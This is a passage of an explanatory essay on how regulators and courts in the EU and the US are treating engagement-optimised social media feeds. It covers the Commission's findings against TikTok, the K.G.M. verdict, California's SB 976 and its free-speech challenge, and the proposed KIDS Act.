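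| Safeguards that seem ineffective | Screen-time tools that are easy to dismiss, and parental controls that take time and skill to set up | Dispersion and the "not interested" button |
| Changes the Commission wants | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender | Rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a signal, improve user controls and test the algorithm regularly |

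The February demands mainly concern features around the ranking rather than the ranking itself. The Danish experiment, in which a short wait reduced teenagers' use, somewhat supports the demand for effective breaks.

The November demands come closer to addressing what TikTok's algorithm optimises for. The Commission says the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit choice to see less of something. Officials also said pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

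An invented formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a feed gives a topic one point for every ten seconds that a user watches it and subtracts five points each time the user presses "not interested". A user watches 20 weight-loss videos for 30 seconds each and presses the button on four of them, so weight loss has 40 points. The same user watches ten cookery videos for 20 seconds each, which gives cookery 20 points. The user would have to press the button nine times in all to put weight loss below cookery, and watching two more weight-loss videos would cancel a press. If viewing time earned no points, weight loss would have −20 and cookery 0.

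Viewing time can affect a feed in several ways. TikTok could stop using past viewing to infer people's interests but still rank videos by how long it predicts they will watch. It could also drop that prediction but still approve only changes to the feed that increase viewing time in A/B tests. A ban on viewing time as a signal would do much less if it covered only inferring interests from past viewing.

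### TikTok's reply and the evidence

TikTok rejected the November findings in a statement to Reuters, quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. It called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The company had told Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

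TikTok can now examine the Commission's evidence and respond. The Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could avoid a fine by offering acceptable changes, as it did in an earlier case about advertising transparency, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure"*, which relays reporting by Politico. The Commission has accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times and has not yet fined it.

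Officials told journalists that they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, which is a sensible precaution but makes the findings hard for outsiders to check.

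It is hard to prove that the feed causes harm, because people who already feel low may seek out sad videos. Article 34 concerns risk, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed harmed a particular person. It still needs good evidence that the feed adds to the risk. An official said the investigation focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest.

TikTok may have better evidence than anyone else. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had made changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death can't show how the feed affects users on average, but if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other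 users would show how much the changes reduced repetition.

### The K.G.M. verdict in Los Angeles

American plaintiffs have sued under negligence law, which can make a company liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. In 2023, a woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. She alleged that they had designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use, and that this had given her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their apps.

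Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* reports $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has to pay two-thirds of the damages, which is $4 million if that share applies to the full $6 million. Both companies are appealing.

K.G.M. focused on the company's own design choices, such as endless scrolling and constant notifications, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The law would probably have blocked a claim that a particular video had harmed her.

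The distinction between design and content is less clear for a recommender than for autoplay. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains, but the harm from a recommender depends partly on which videos it repeats. The European case against TikTok combines a claim about design, that the feed ranks by engagement, with a claim about the subjects of the videos. An American company facing the same case could argue that it was really about other people's posts.

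The K.G.M. case covered algorithmic amplification along with beauty filters, notifications and endless scrolling, so the verdict does not establish that ranking by engagement is negligent in itself. The case also concerned only one person, so it cannot settle how much harm these apps do to children in general. Experiments do not settle that either. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on well-being when adults on X changed feeds for about seven weeks, but this is little evidence about the effects on a child who used several apps for years.

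The damages are small for companies of this size, and paying them would not by itself change a feed. The companies face more pressure from the other cases. K.G.M. was the first of 1,600 plaintiffs in a consolidated action, and her trial was a *bellwether*, a test of how juries respond to the main evidence and arguments. If every plaintiff received $6 million, the total would be $9.6 billion. Other juries may decide differently, but the verdict could influence a settlement.

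A New Mexico court imposed a much larger penalty on Meta, $375 million, under the state's Unfair Practices Act. Computer Weekly describes the violation as a failure to protect young users from child predators, so the case does little to clarify what a feed may optimise.

### California's limits on personalised feeds

California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, known as SB 976, in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, sets out three provisions that TikTok is challenging:

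- A platform may not give a minor an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent.
- It must provide a parental tool that limits a minor to one hour a day of such feeds unless the parent changes the setting.
- It must let a parent make the minor's default feed one that is not personalised.

From January 2027, platforms must also check whether their Californian users are adults. Courts have blocked some other parts of the law, including limits on notifications at certain hours and a rule hiding like counts from minors by default.

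SB 976 defines an "addictive feed" as a personalised stream built from a user's past behaviour. A feed that used a teenager's past behaviour to predict which videos they would later be glad to have watched would therefore need parental consent, but a list of the most-watched videos in the country would not, even though it ranks by engagement. The law regulates personalisation and the default settings for minors, but not what a feed is optimised for.

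The emphasis on defaults is well founded, because most users don't change them. The Digital Services Act entitles people to a feed that is not personalised, but one European official said only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. Under SB 976, a minor can have a personalised feed only if a parent consents. But removing personalisation also removes its benefits, as Facebook found when it almost entirely turned off ranking for a few users.

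### Whether a personalised feed is speech

TikTok, Meta and Google challenged SB 976 under the First Amendment. TikTok argues that the For You feed is its own editorial speech, like a newspaper's choice of stories. It told the court that people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025, far more than anyone could sort through.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the contested provisions while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains how Davila distinguished the case from *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation choices as protected expression. Davila accepted that a decision to bar self-harm content expresses a value judgement, but he wrote that a personalised feed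 is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. In his example, a platform recommends cat videos because its algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, even if its managers have no opinion about cats.

The comparison with a mirror leaves out that the platform chooses the weights. In the earlier example using X's weights, changing only the weight of replies moved a political insult from first place to last. This gives some support to TikTok's claim that it makes its own choices. But it doesn't show that those choices express a message, since a company can choose weights just to keep people watching.

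The ruling could also give more protection to feeds that rank by values the platform has chosen. A platform that promoted posts it considered accurate or constructive could argue that its ranking, like moderation, expressed a judgement. A law covering all personalised feeds might then be easier to defend against a platform that maximised viewing time than against one that promoted such posts.

TikTok has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and must follow the law in the meantime. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the state's October filing, in which Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". At a hearing in June, the state had cited the case of a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video appeared in her feed. Her case shows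 how serious the harm from one video can be, but it is weaker evidence against personalisation, because a feed of generally popular videos could have shown her the same one.

### What would replace engagement

None of these actions requires a platform to adopt a particular new objective. SB 976 restricts one kind of feed, and the K.G.M. damages leave Meta and Google to decide what to change. The Commission wants TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight, but few users press buttons such as "see less often", so TikTok would still need a way to rank videos for everyone else. If it replaced viewing time with comments, it could repeat Facebook's experience with "meaningful social interactions".

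The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would go further for children. Martin reports that it would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals, and that officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Read literally, "solely" would allow a formula that gave 99% of its weight to viewing time and 1% to survey answers.

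Other parts of the proposal may matter more. According to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*, it would ban infinite scroll without stopping points for minors and let them adjust and reset their recommenders. The largest platforms would have to prove that their services are safe by design and submit a compliance plan to the Commission and an independent auditor. AI companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors and could not simulate relationships in ways that create emotional dependency.

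A good reason not to write an objective into law is that a platform could learn to exploit any measure a regulator chose. A regulator could instead limit a specific harm and leave the objective and the rest of the ranking to the platform. Isola proposes judging TikTok's safeguards by whether people receive fewer and shorter runs of recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. An auditor could measure this on test accounts before and after a change to the feed. The platform could then no longer defend a safeguard by counting how many people had switched it on.
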